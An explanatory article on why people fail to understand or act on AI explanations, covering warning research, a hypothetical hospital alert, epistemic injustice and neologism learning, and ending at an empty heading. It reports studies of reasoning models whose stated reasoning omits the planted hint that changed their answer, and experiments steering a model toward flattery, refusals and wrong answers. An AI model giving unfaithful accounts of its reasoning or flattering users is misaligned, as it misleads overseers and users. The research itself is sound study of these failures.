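# Remedies for humans failing to understand or act on explanations from AI systems

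## What can go wrong between an AI's explanation and a person's action?

Artificial intelligence systems increasingly give reasons along with their outputs. A bank's model may list the factors behind a refused loan, a chatbot may write out its reasoning before it answers, and the display in a partly automated car may show why the driver should take the wheel. Each of these is an explanation, which is an account, by or about an AI system, of why the system produced an output or what it has detected. The listener is the person who receives the explanation and should use it. Some listeners are overseers, whose job is to watch an AI system and correct or stop it. Others are decision subjects, the people whom an AI-assisted decision is about. Uptake is the listener's response to the explanation, which includes understanding it, weighing it and acting on it.

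People who are given an explanation may not use it, or may use it wrongly. Bove, Laugel and colleagues noted in *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) that research on these failures has mostly focused on the technical side and much less on the person reading the explanation.

The problem has become more urgent as AI systems do more of the work of building AI systems. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in an editorial in *Science* in June 2026 that human understanding of AI is falling behind. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they distinguish operational opacity, where people can see a system's results but find it increasingly hard to explain how it works, from interactional opacity, where AI agents communicate with one another in ways that people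 can no longer follow. In their view, people don't need to understand every parameter, and partial understanding is useful if it catches a risk early. They also fear that people will gradually lose interest in understanding AI, which better explanations alone would not fix. The editorial presents no measurements of its own, but other researchers have studied the failures it describes for decades in more ordinary settings, such as warning labels.

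### Kinds of explanation

A feature importance explanation shows how much each input contributed to a prediction. If a bank's model turns down a loan, the applicant might see a bar chart showing that a short employment history lowered the score most, a missed payment lowered it a little, and a good salary raised it. These explanations are usually local, meaning that they cover one prediction, while a global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model.

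A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. For example, a loan applicant might be told that two more years in the same job would have got them the loan. Some people find this closer to what they need. Bove and colleagues cite a design workshop for a diagnostic tool in which many doctors said they would prefer alternative hypotheses to the feature importance display the designers first built.

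Language models can also write out their reasons. A model asked which of two drugs suits a patient might write that the first drug strains the kidneys, that this patient's kidneys are weak, and that the second drug is therefore safer. Researchers call such steps a chain of thought when the model writes them before its answer.

The last kind is an alert with a stated reason. *Toward AI standardization* (2025), a paper on automated driving, contrasts "Take over, construction zone ahead" with a bare command to take over. The command is quick and hard to misunderstand, while the reason may make the system more transparent. The paper leaves to further research which works better in a mild hazard and which in an immediate one.

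### Five stages in one hospital case

In a hypothetical case, an AI system on a surgical ward uses monitor data and patient records to estimate which patients are likely to get worse in the next few hours. One night, it raises an alert for a man who is developing a blood infection two days after an operation. The alert is correct and includes a short list of reasons. For it to help him, the nurse on duty has to notice it, know the concepts it depends on, read it correctly, give it the right weight, and be able and willing to act.

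Suppose the alert appears as a small amber tab on a screen at the nurses' station. The nurse is at another bedside, and when she comes back she doesn't look at the tab, because some tab is amber every night. The alert's wording makes no difference, since she never reads it. Psychologists call this fading response to a familiar signal habituation. People also overlook signals in web browsers. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) cites an eye-tracking study in which most people on secure websites did not even try to look for the lock icon that marks a secure connection.

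On another night she does read it. The main reason listed is a pattern the system has found in heart rate, breathing and skin temperature, a set of small changes that tend to occur together before a collapse. Clinicians have no name for this pattern and no textbook describes it, so the developers made up a label. The nurse knows every word on the screen but still can't tell what the system has found. This is a conceptual gap, the lack of a shared concept that she needs to understand the explanation. She could look up ordinary jargon, but she can't look up this pattern.

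The nurse may also be familiar with the reasons on the list but misread them. The man's blood pressure medicine is high on the list, so she concludes that it is making him ill and asks the doctor to stop it. But the list only shows that the entry for this medicine raised the model's score, perhaps because patients who take it tend to be older and frailer. Her conclusion is outside the list's explanatory scope, which is the set of conclusions the list supports. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) examines another mistake people make, which is to treat an explanation of one case as a description of the whole model. The nurse would make this mistake if she decided that the system always gives blood pressure medicine a lot of weight.

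Next, let her understand the list perfectly well. The last several alerts on this ward came to nothing, and she decides that this one will too. That is underreliance, the rejection of AI advice when it is right. Its opposite, overreliance, might occur one bed further along, where a patient looks grey and sweaty but has no alert against his name, and she lets the quiet screen reassure her. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, is one route to that mistake. The right weight is hard to state in advance, because some discounting after a run of false alarms is perfectly sensible. (Philosophers study related failures between people: hermeneutical injustice, where unequal power leaves an experience without shared concepts, and testimonial injustice, where prejudice costs a speaker credibility.)

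Finally, the nurse may believe the alert and still not act on it. She may be unable to, because the ward's rules don't let her order blood tests and the doctor on call is in the operating theatre. Or she could ring a senior doctor at home but doesn't, because the last nurse who woke him over a computer alert was reprimanded. Training her to read alerts would solve neither problem.

On most of these nights, the hospital's log would show the same two facts, that an alert went out and that the patient got no treatment. Investigators who looked no further would probably write "human error" each time. Cranor offers her framework partly to help the people who run a system look for the root cause of the failure.

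### Where the stages come from

The five stages condense two older models, neither of which was designed for AI explanations. Michael Wogalter, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and his colleagues introduced the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP, in 1999 to explain why people heed or ignore warnings on products and signs. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a source sending a warning through a channel to a receiver, who processes it in stages: attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, motivation, and finally behaviour. Processing can stop at any of these stages, according to *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001). A later version, set out in *Preface to the Special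 Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010), splits attention into switching to the warning and staying with it long enough to take it in. It also adds the surroundings, such as poor lighting or other people, and the receiver's personal characteristics.

According to the same research, the text of a warning should have a signal word such as "DANGER", name the hazard, describe the consequences, and tell the reader what to do. The hospital alert has a signal, names a hazard, and gives some reasons for believing in the hazard, but it contains no instruction. A designer could improve the statistical explanation a great deal without noticing that the instruction is missing.

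Lorrie Cranor, of Carnegie Mellon University, adapted C-HIP to computer security, where people must respond to things such as browser warnings and password policies. She added two components, capability and interference. Capability matters because organisations sometimes ask people to do things they cannot do, such as remembering random strings of characters. Interference is anything that stops a message from arriving as its sender intended, whether a technical fault or an attacker who forges the signal. She poses her framework as questions, including whether users notice the communication, understand it, believe it is accurate and are capable of the right action. She also borrows two "gulfs" from the design theorist Donald Norman. A user who knows her anti-virus software is out of date but can't find the menu item to update it faces a gulf of execution. If she changes a setting and can't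 tell whether the change worked, she faces a gulf of evaluation.

| Stage for an AI explanation | Stage in C-HIP | Component in Cranor's framework |
|---|---|---|
| The listener notices it | Attention | Communication delivery |
| The listener has the concepts | Comprehension | Comprehension, knowledge and experience |
| The listener reads it correctly | Comprehension | Comprehension |
| The listener gives it the right weight | Attitudes and beliefs | Attitudes and beliefs |
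| The listener can act, and does | Motivation, behaviour | Knowledge acquisition, motivation, capabilities, behaviour |

Both older models treat comprehension as a single step. That makes sense for a chemical label, whose author knows what it means and can pick familiar words. But an AI system may detect something for which nobody has a word yet, so a model of AI explanations needs a separate stage for missing concepts. The older models also need a different measure of success. Research on warnings largely measures compliance, which is reasonable if the warning is true. An AI alert may be wrong, and a nurse who obeys every alert shows bad judgement when the system errs, despite full compliance.

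The stages also don't necessarily describe what happens in a person's head. Cranor calls her framework a checklist, deliberately leaves the relations between its parts vague, and warns that people may skip or repeat steps. An experiment by Visschers, Ruiter and Kools supports her point. They compared ways of getting computer users to correct their posture and found that an on-screen warning produced significantly more correct adjustments than an educational brochure did. Their questionnaires suggested that heightened attention alone explained the effect, without changes in knowledge, attitude or motivation. However, correcting your posture when prompted is much easier than deciding whether a patient has an infection, so the result may not apply to harder decisions like that.

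A checklist that runs from message to behaviour also fits poorly when the person and the system keep responding to each other. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, say the field still lacks a process account linking psychological mechanisms to the design of human-AI systems, and they propose one in which person and machine form coupled control loops. The simpler sequence of stages is still mostly sufficient for finding where a given explanation failed.

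### When the explanation itself is false

In the hospital example so far, the alert has been right, and every failure has come after it appeared on the screen. Failures can also start earlier, because Bove and colleagues say an explanation succeeds only if the model's prediction is accurate, the explanation is faithful and meets the user's needs, and the user understands it and uses it properly. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the AI system actually did.

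A typology based on a literature review divides failures into those on the system's side and those on the user's. On the system's side, an explanation may mislead because the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Explanations may also be contradictory, as when parts of one explanation conflict, similar cases get different explanations, or two methods disagree about the same case. On the user's side, the explanation may come in a form that does not answer the user's question, its content may clash with what an expert already knows, or a cognitive bias may distort how the user reads it. According to the review, a clash with expert knowledge is not always a failure, since it can expose a fault in the model or lead to a discovery.

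In practice the two sides overlap. When two patients who seem alike to the nurse get quite different lists of reasons, there are several possible causes. The explanation method may rely on random sampling and give unsteady results. The model itself may treat the two patients very differently, in which case the lists accurately reflect an abrupt change in its behaviour. Or the patients may differ in a way that matters to the model but that the nurse does not see. A remedy aimed at the wrong cause can go badly wrong. Bove and colleagues point out that some researchers, on finding that two popular explanation methods disagreed, proposed training new models on which the methods would agree, which changes the model to suit the tools for explaining it.

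They advise assessing an explanation's faithfulness before anything else about it. Developers can do this technical work without recruiting users, and until they do, nobody can tell what a user's confusion means. Their advice seems right, but it is hard to follow because, as they concede, researchers have not settled how to define or measure faithfulness.

A language model's verbal reasons show the difficulty best, because they read like a record of how it reached its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that change their answer when someone reorders the options in a multiple-choice question, then give a logical-sounding argument that doesn't mention the reordering. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured a similar effect in 12 openly available reasoning models. He planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and, where a hint had changed the answer, checked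 whether the chain of thought mentioned it. The share of these cases in which it did ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. A cruder keyword count found such mentions in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6% of their final answers, which are often all that a person sees. The exact rates should be treated with some caution, because in Young's earlier work three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

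Even where a chain of thought leaves nothing out, a reader may not be able to tell which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define the importance of a reasoning step as its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its eventual answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after step a is added. Both were estimated by letting the model finish its reasoning many times from each point. In one geometry problem, two sentences announcing a search for an error looked almost interchangeable, but the first left the probability unchanged and the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that judged such steps from the text alone did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the data allowed. The test used small models, mostly mathematics problems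 and no human judges, so it doesn't measure how well people would do, but it gives a reason to doubt that careful reading is enough to identify the steps that matter.

Back on the ward, suppose the screen gives rapid breathing as the reason for the alert, but the model's score rose because a doctor had ordered an unusual blood test that afternoon. The nurse notices the alert, understands it, takes it seriously and goes straight to the bedside. She counts the man's breaths, finds them normal, and reasonably concludes that the alert was a false alarm. Clearer wording, better training or more staff would only have led her to the same conclusion sooner.

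## What does the study of epistemic injustice say about remedies?

Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice are forms of epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone in their capacity as a knower. Miranda Fricker set out these terms in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), and her remedy for each injustice depends on the listener.

### Fricker's two injustices

One of Fricker's main cases of testimonial injustice comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in the 1930s. Tom Robinson, a Black man whom a white woman has falsely accused of rape, tells the court the truth, and the jury doesn't believe him. The jurors understand what he says, but their prejudice outweighs the good evidence for his story.

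Fricker's remedy is a virtue she calls testimonial justice. A listener with this virtue recognizes that prejudice may have lowered her estimate of a speaker, and she raises it to compensate. She doesn't have to believe everyone. Pozzi (2023), in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, points out that a doctor with valid reasons to distrust a patient may discount what the patient says. It is unjust to discount it for bad reasons, such as the patient's sex or race.

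Hermeneutical injustice comes from missing concepts rather than prejudice against the speaker. In *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping*, Clanchy (2026) retells Fricker's best-known example. In 1974 Carmita Wood was an administrative assistant in the physics department at Cornell University, where a professor kept touching her against her wishes. She left the job and applied for unemployment benefits. When an official asked why she had resigned, she couldn't find words for what had happened and said only that her reasons were "personal", so he turned her down. She then sought help from a women's group run by a former colleague. At one of its meetings the women came up with the term "sexual harassment", but too late for Wood to get her benefits.

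Fricker considers this an injustice, not just bad luck, because women were underrepresented in journalism, politics, law and academia, the professions that produce and spread concepts. With better representation, they would probably have named the behaviour sooner. The virtue she recommends is to consider whether a speaker is struggling because no suitable concept exists and, if so, to give the speaker's words more credence. An official with this virtue might have taken "personal" as a sign of something serious and asked a further question.

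The more lasting remedy was the term itself, which campaigners went on to spread. But a term helps only if listeners draw the right conclusions from it. Clanchy follows the philosopher Rachel Fraser in judging a concept by the inferences a particular listener will make. If Wood had said that the professor flirted excessively, the official would have understood the words but probably not concluded that the professor had seriously wronged her. Similarly, a juror who believes that real victims always fight back will take "she did not resist" to mean that no rape occurred. One proposed remedy is to teach juries about such myths at the start of a trial. Developers who coin words for patterns inside AI models have a similar problem, since users may be able to repeat a definition and still infer the wrong things from it.

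### Listeners who decline to learn

Both of Fricker's virtues assume a listener who wants to understand. In 2012, Gaile Pohlhaus coined the term "willful hermeneutical ignorance" for cases where members of a dominant group refuse to learn concepts that a marginalised group already has. That same year, Kristie Dotson called the resulting wrong "contributory injustice". The speaker here understands her own experience and has words for it. Mollema (2025) explains in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* that the listener could adopt better concepts but refuses to.

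Clanchy takes an example from the philosopher Ezgi Sertler about American asylum law. Immigration judges readily accept that female genital mutilation is persecution of women, but they often don't accept that domestic violence is. Sertler argues that condemning genital mutilation flatters the United States because it is rare there, whereas domestic violence is common. The judges already know what domestic violence and persecution are, so another word would not help the women seeking asylum.

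The usual remedies work poorly against this kind of refusal. Campaigners can't spread a concept to people who won't listen, teachers can't correct the inferences of people who won't learn, and someone who refuses to learn is unlikely to cultivate a virtue of good listening. Dotson proposes inducing such people to enter into other ways of living and thinking, which she calls "world"-travelling, but she admits that this is often difficult.

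It can also be hard to tell whether someone is refusing to understand. In Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, a carpenter recovering from a heart attack applies for a disability benefit. The assessor asks whether he can lift his arms and dial a telephone, concludes that he is fit for work, and won't listen when he tries to explain. Clanchy reads this as wilful ignorance, but allows that the assessor may understand perfectly well and be using the carpenter's answers as an excuse. A third possibility is that she has never learned that an invisible illness can stop someone working, which is the only case where training would be much use.

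### Better listeners or better institutions?

Wilful ignorance is one reason to doubt that individual virtue is enough, and Elizabeth Anderson gave a more general one. In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012), she agrees that Fricker's virtues matter but argues that the systems a society uses to gather and assess testimony must also be just. Fricker accepts that some prejudices are so entrenched that people rarely notice them, let alone correct them. Institutions can also shut people out without anyone deciding to, which Anderson calls structural exclusion.

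Suppose a hospital's complaints office accepts only typed forms in English. The staff may treat every complaint they read fairly, but they will never read one from a patient who can't write English. The hospital has to change the form so that those patients can complain, because telling staff to correct for prejudice wouldn't remove the language barrier.

Anderson's broader remedy is integration, which means bringing different people and institutions into inquiry together. On her view, groups that live and work apart don't share concepts and seldom hear each other's testimony. Wood's case complicates this proposal because the concept of sexual harassment came from a group of women who met on their own. They might well not have reached it with the professor's colleagues in the room. It may be better to work out a concept in a separate group and then use mixed groups to get other people to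 adopt it.

Defenders of virtue reply that institutional reform depends on the people who carry it out. Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson*, argues that a purely structural remedy, which doesn't make people rethink their habits, risks being ineffective and perhaps illegitimate, since rules need the support of the people who live under them. For example, if a hospital requires doctors to record each patient's own account of their pain, a dismissive doctor can still write only three words. Christman offers his argument as a complement to Anderson's view, and he quotes her remark that structures can "enable individual virtue to work". Even a sympathetic doctor, for instance, can't listen properly with only four minutes per patient. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, and Anderson seems right to look first at structures when the same people go unheard whoever is on duty.

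Doan (2018), in *Resisting Structural Epistemic Injustice*, also objects to Fricker-inspired remedies, from the standpoint of people engaged in political struggles. Clanchy describes Doan's example of Flint, Michigan, where the state governor appointed emergency managers to take over the city's government. The managers gave too little weight to residents' reports that the water was contaminated. More credibility would have helped the residents, but they needed it so badly only because the managers controlled the water.

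### Removing the need to be understood

Clanchy generalises this last point with the term hermeneutical gatekeeping, which covers cases where someone controls a good that another person needs and will provide it only if that person makes something about themselves understood. Wood needed the official to understand her because New York refused benefits to anyone who had left a job entirely voluntarily. Under a generous universal basic income, she would not have had to explain her resignation to him, so the missing concept would not have cost her the money.

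Most remedies help people get past gatekeepers, whereas Clanchy wants to remove some gatekeeping or find ways round it. In England, for example, a trans person who wants gender-affirming care from the National Health Service must first satisfy two psychiatrically trained doctors at separate appointments. Under an informed consent model, patients who are suitably informed and able to consent would decide for themselves. Where the people in charge won't cooperate, others can sometimes bypass them, as when a local mutual aid group supports someone whose benefit claim has failed. The main advantage of these remedies over new vocabulary is that they work equally well whether the gatekeeper is unable or unwilling to understand.

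Remedies that remove gatekeeping have clear limits. Clanchy accepts that some gatekeeping is unavoidable, since a court can't give redress for sexual harassment without finding out what happened. Some gatekeeping is also fairly harmless, because a gatekeeper who shares the applicant's concepts is less likely to misunderstand. And a basic income would not have helped Wood understand her experience or explain it to her friends. Clanchy leaves open when a gate should be removed, which is often hard to decide because eligibility rules also exist to keep limited money for the people who need it most.

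### What carries over to machines

The distinction between missing concepts and misplaced credibility applies well to explanations from AI systems. The nurse on the surgical ward, for example, sees an alert for a pattern that clinicians have no name for. Urging her to trust the system more might make her act on the alert, but she still wouldn't understand what the system had found. If she understands the pattern but ignores the alert because the last several were false, teaching her a name for it won't change her mind. The hospital needs to know which problem it has before it pays for either remedy.

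The moral part of the theory carries over much less easily. In Fricker's central cases, a speaker with little power lacks the words, and the listener decides what happens to her. On the ward, the listener lacks the concept, and nobody has excluded the machine from journalism or the law. Clinicians have no word for the pattern because nobody had noticed it, not because of unequal power, so this conceptual gap isn't a hermeneutical injustice.

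A nurse who disbelieves an AI system does not necessarily wrong it. To show that she does, someone would have to argue that the system is a knower and that people can wrong it, and the fact that it produces true sentences doesn't establish either claim. If she ignores a correct alert, the patient may have a serious complaint, but it is that the hospital failed to care for him, since nobody disbelieved anything he said.

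Disbelief in a machine may also be deserved. A speaker's race is no evidence of whether he is telling the truth, but if nine in ten alarms have been false, a nurse has good reason to doubt the next one. It is therefore risky to apply to AI systems Fricker's advice to give extra credence to a speaker who is struggling for words. A model's confusing explanation may reflect a real pattern that nobody has named, or it may reflect a fault, and giving it extra credence won't help the nurse tell which. Nor will fluency, since Young found that reasoning models often leave out the hint that changed their answer. She would do better to examine the patient and check how often similar alerts have been right. Rejecting whatever an AI system produces, regardless of its record, is still an error that resembles prejudice, and it is a mistake because patients suffer from it.

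Clanchy's proposal applies to AI alerts in a modified form. If a hospital waits for the nurse to understand an alert, the patient's care depends on her understanding. The hospital could instead have every alert trigger a cheap and harmless check, such as an extra set of observations, whether or not she understands the reasons. This is plausible only if staff can cope with the number of false alarms, and it would be a bad way to decide on surgery.

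### Who answers for a machine's claims?

Listeners can hold a person to their testimony. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that listeners can't do this with a machine. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action that makes the speaker responsible for defending the claim with reasons and acting consistently with it. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't understand that this is a reason to get out. The child has said the words without really making the claim. Sparrow and Flenady add the premise, which most writers on the ethics of AI accept, that machines can't bear moral responsibility for their actions. If both premises are true, a machine can't assert anything, and its output isn't testimony.

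Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a human being vouches for it. They agree that a person who hears Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "That is red" in front of red things, can infer that something red is nearby. But they argue that the person who draws the inference, or whoever told her that the parrot was reliable, has to answer for it. People rarely notice this with machines such as thermometers, which they learn from every day, because a manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for them already.

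The argument depends on contestable premises. Someone who thinks that advanced AI systems can be moral agents will reject it. Sparrow and Flenady also deny that AI outputs have conceptual content, but they mention a book in which Cappelen and Dever take the opposite view. The practical advice is easier to accept than the theory behind it. Somebody with suitable expertise and a record of sound judgement should vouch for a system and be able to give reasons for relying on it. A complete account of its inner workings isn't always necessary, since long observation of its reliability may be enough.

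On the ward, the manufacturer and the hospital's clinical leaders could vouch for the alerts by publishing how often they have been right. The nurse could then ask who vouches for the system and on what evidence, which is more useful than asking whether to believe the machine. If the hospital instead made her sign for each alert, it would hold her responsible for claims she cannot check. Sparrow and Flenady regard that as an injustice to the person who signs.

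Even good vouching is provisional, because a community may later find that relying on the system was irresponsible. On this view, people can cover over the testimony gap but never close it. Reliability also doesn't settle how a system should be used. If police use a predictive system to justify arresting members of an already over-policed minority, experts can testify that the system works as intended, but whether police should use it that way is for everyone affected to decide.

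### When a score outweighs a patient's word

The theory of epistemic injustice needs much less adjustment when the person nobody believes is a decision subject. In the United States, software called NarxCare shows doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Pozzi describes how a hospital discharged a woman named Kathryn in July 2020 while she was still unwell, and told her that some of the risk scores in her chart were high. Kathryn knew that she had never misused drugs, but her word counted for little. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) reports that her record included medicine for her pet, which had counted toward the score.

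The company doesn't fully disclose how it calculates the scores. According to the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, whose work both papers cite, the inputs include a criminal record, a history of sexual assault and the distance a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy. People in rural areas travel a long way for ordinary reasons. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also cite a study in which 20% of patients flagged for apparently shopping around among doctors and pharmacies had cancer.

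Pozzi argues that doctors treat the score as a marker of trustworthiness, using it to judge whether to believe a patient. Pain often has no visible cause, so the patient's report may be the only evidence, and a high score discredits that report. Removing biased inputs would make the scores fairer, but a doctor could still decide by the score without asking the patient anything.

Fricker's virtue of testimonial justice offers little protection here. A doctor may believe the patient and still refuse the prescription, because prescribing opioids despite a high score risks legal liability and even the loss of the doctor's licence. In ordinary cases of prejudice, a fairer colleague can sometimes correct the injustice, but in this case the colleague faces the same score and legal risk. Pozzi therefore calls the injustice structural, in Anderson's sense, and acknowledges that her paper offers no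 solution.

The score gets too much credibility and the patient too little, so a campaign to make doctors trust AI more would make matters worse.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio do propose a remedy, which they build on the idea of meaningful human control. One condition for such control is that the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules responds to the relevant reasons of the people involved. Another is that at least one person understands what the system can really do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. The paper concentrates on responsiveness to reasons, and describes three ways in which patients' reasons drop out:

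- Doctors treat patients as sources of data and don't ask for their account.
- Patients whom doctors repeatedly dismiss lose confidence and become less able to give an account at all.
- Patients who could give one hold it back because they expect the doctor not to understand or value it. Dotson calls this testimonial smothering.

For Kathryn, a responsive system might have meant a quick way to get her pet's medicine off her record, and a doctor who could overrule the score without fearing for her licence. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio want patients and clinicians to have real power over how such systems are designed and used. Inviting them to meetings isn't enough, because designers may just fit their comments to a problem already defined. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio favour the approach of the "design justice" movement, which calls this kind of participation extractive. They also favour public support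 for other ways of developing technology and limits on the power of large technology companies. They leave concrete proposals to future research, so nobody yet knows how well this would work in a clinic.

Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl argue in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (2024) that profiling isolates people from one another, a condition they call epistemic fragmentation. Carmita Wood could talk to other women about what had happened to her, but a woman who is never shown advertisements for well-paid jobs may not realise that other people see them. She may therefore not know she has anything to complain about. Even a clear explanation of her own profile would not show her what other people see, so the argument favours remedies that let people compare their experiences, such as a public archive of who was shown what.

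### Harm that remains after an explanation

Some decision subjects have all the concepts they need and still can't come to terms with what happened. Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, use the term hermeneutic harm for the emotional and psychological pain of a prolonged inability to make sense of an event in one's life. This differs from hermeneutical injustice. It can occur even when an expert is able to explain the event and the AI system showed no error or bias.

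Rebera and colleagues imagine a bank whose AI system refuses a loan to a small-business owner with a strong application. The bank sends her a huge data file that she can't read, and a meeting with its technical staff doesn't help her understand the decision. In another version, the bank manager goes through the application with her, answers her objections and suggests other kinds of credit. She still doesn't get the loan, and may still think the criteria are unfair, but she can make sense of the refusal. Rebera and colleagues attribute this partly to the content of the explanation and partly to the respect the manager shows in giving it. They doubt that AI systems can fully provide that respect, although better conversational explanations could help. Keeping a human explainer for important decisions would be safer, but the bank would lose some of the savings it bought the system for.

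Aiming for this kind of relief is risky. Rebera and colleagues say that when people try to make sense of an event, the truth of an account matters less than whether it is coherent and fits their expectations. The manager could therefore satisfy the business owner with an explanation that has nothing to do with why the model refused her. The researchers acknowledge that too much emphasis on psychologically fitting explanations would make it easier to deceive people, which is another reason to check faithfulness first.

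In the hardest cases that Rebera and colleagues discuss, even a true and considerate explanation isn't enough. In one, a self-driving car calculates that stopping for a pedestrian would cause a pile-up behind it, and hits him. The injured man may fully understand the calculation and still find it intolerable that a machine made it about him. The researchers suggest making it clearer who is responsible for such decisions, and accept that people may sometimes have to adjust their expectations of how machines will treat them. They also suggest setting up bodies to offer victims therapeutic, legal or financial support, whatever the cause of the harm.

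## Can new words and concepts make AI explanations understandable?

The developers of the surgical ward's alert had already tried to close the conceptual gap by making up a label for the unnamed pattern, but the nurse still couldn't tell what the system had found. The women who began to remedy a hermeneutical injustice by coining "sexual harassment" already knew the experience and lacked only the term. The nurse lacks both, so a label can help her only if somebody also teaches her the concept behind it.

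Some AI researchers think people will need many neologisms, or new words that let people and a model refer to the same concept.

### The case for new words

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines each have some concepts the other lacks, and that even the concepts they seem to share would differ on close inspection. Its example of a concept that only a machine has comes from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, whose move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol surprised experts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suppose that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern on the board that people have yet to work out.

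A useful word has to be neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, while "thing" fits almost everything and so conveys very little. Explanations of AI systems can have either problem. A complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed for anyone to use. The remark that a chess program will give up pieces for a better position is easy to follow but too vague to help anyone decide when to trust the program. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want words between these extremes that people can reuse in many situations and combine with words they already have.

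The right level also depends on the listener. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. A neologism should name something in that zone. A concept that an intensive care specialist could learn from a few cases may be too hard for a new nurse, however good the word for it is.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also think that new words protect researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017 OpenAI described a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the unit's concept a new label, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", to remind people that the concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has found.

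### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way of making such words. A language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before it does anything else with it. Neologism learning creates one new embedding and leaves the rest of the model alone:

1. The researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary. As a starting point, they give it the embedding of an ordinary word unrelated to the concept, such as "single".
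2. They freeze every other number in the model, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the new word.
3. They take a set of questions and add a request to each, such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. They pair each question with one answer that shows the concept and one typical answer that doesn't.
4. They adjust the new embedding until the model favours answers that show the concept.
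5. They ask the model in plain English what the word means. They call its reply a self-verbalization.
6. They replace the word with this description in a prompt and measure whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way. This is plug-in evaluation.

The training in step 4 solves this problem:

minimise, over E(w), the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

E(w) is the embedding of the new word w, x is a question that contains the word, y⁺ is the answer that shows the concept, and y⁻ is the typical answer. The loss L falls as the model makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻, and as the probability of y⁺ itself rises.

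Hewitt and colleagues tried this with seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They trained each word on 2,100 examples and tested it on 100 other questions. A score of 0% means the model behaved as usual, and 100% means it showed the concept as strongly as the training examples did.

| Concept | New word | Description in English | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
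| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words controlled the model very well, except for the one meant to produce long answers. The researchers got the descriptions by giving Gemma a twelve-question questionnaire about each word and having a stronger model condense the replies into a single instruction. Gemma had seen only examples of answers, never a definition of any of the words, so it's surprising how well the descriptions worked.

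They also trained words for five more complex concepts from AxBench, a set of tests for steering language models. One concept was writing that refers to islands and related things. Asked how to get promoted, a model might describe the reader as surrounded by water with no way to reach the "promotion mainland". For four of the five concepts, the new word scored about as well as the examples it was trained on. The word for the fifth concept, about payments, scored 1.54 out of 2, while its examples scored 1.72.

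All of these concepts already have English names or descriptions. The researchers made the training examples by asking a model, in ordinary English, for short or flattering answers. The results therefore show that people can use a new word to convey a familiar concept to a model, but an explanation has to help people understand a concept from the model that is unfamiliar to them.

An experiment by Hewitt and colleagues came closer to testing an unfamiliar concept. They trained three new words together: one for short answers, one for answers with more numbers, and one for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable than a reference answer. People can define that last quality but have no everyday word for it. When the prompt used the new word for it, 67% of Gemma's answers had the quality, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. For short answers,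 the examples worked better, at 92% compared with 74% for the new word.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had already made a small attempt in the opposite direction. They had a Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe in this new sense, the model wrote an effusive one. When they asked for an extremely "not good" one, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest, which an overseer might well want to know about a model that grades other models' answers. But the effect was modest, since the "good" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2.

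### Words that work only for machines

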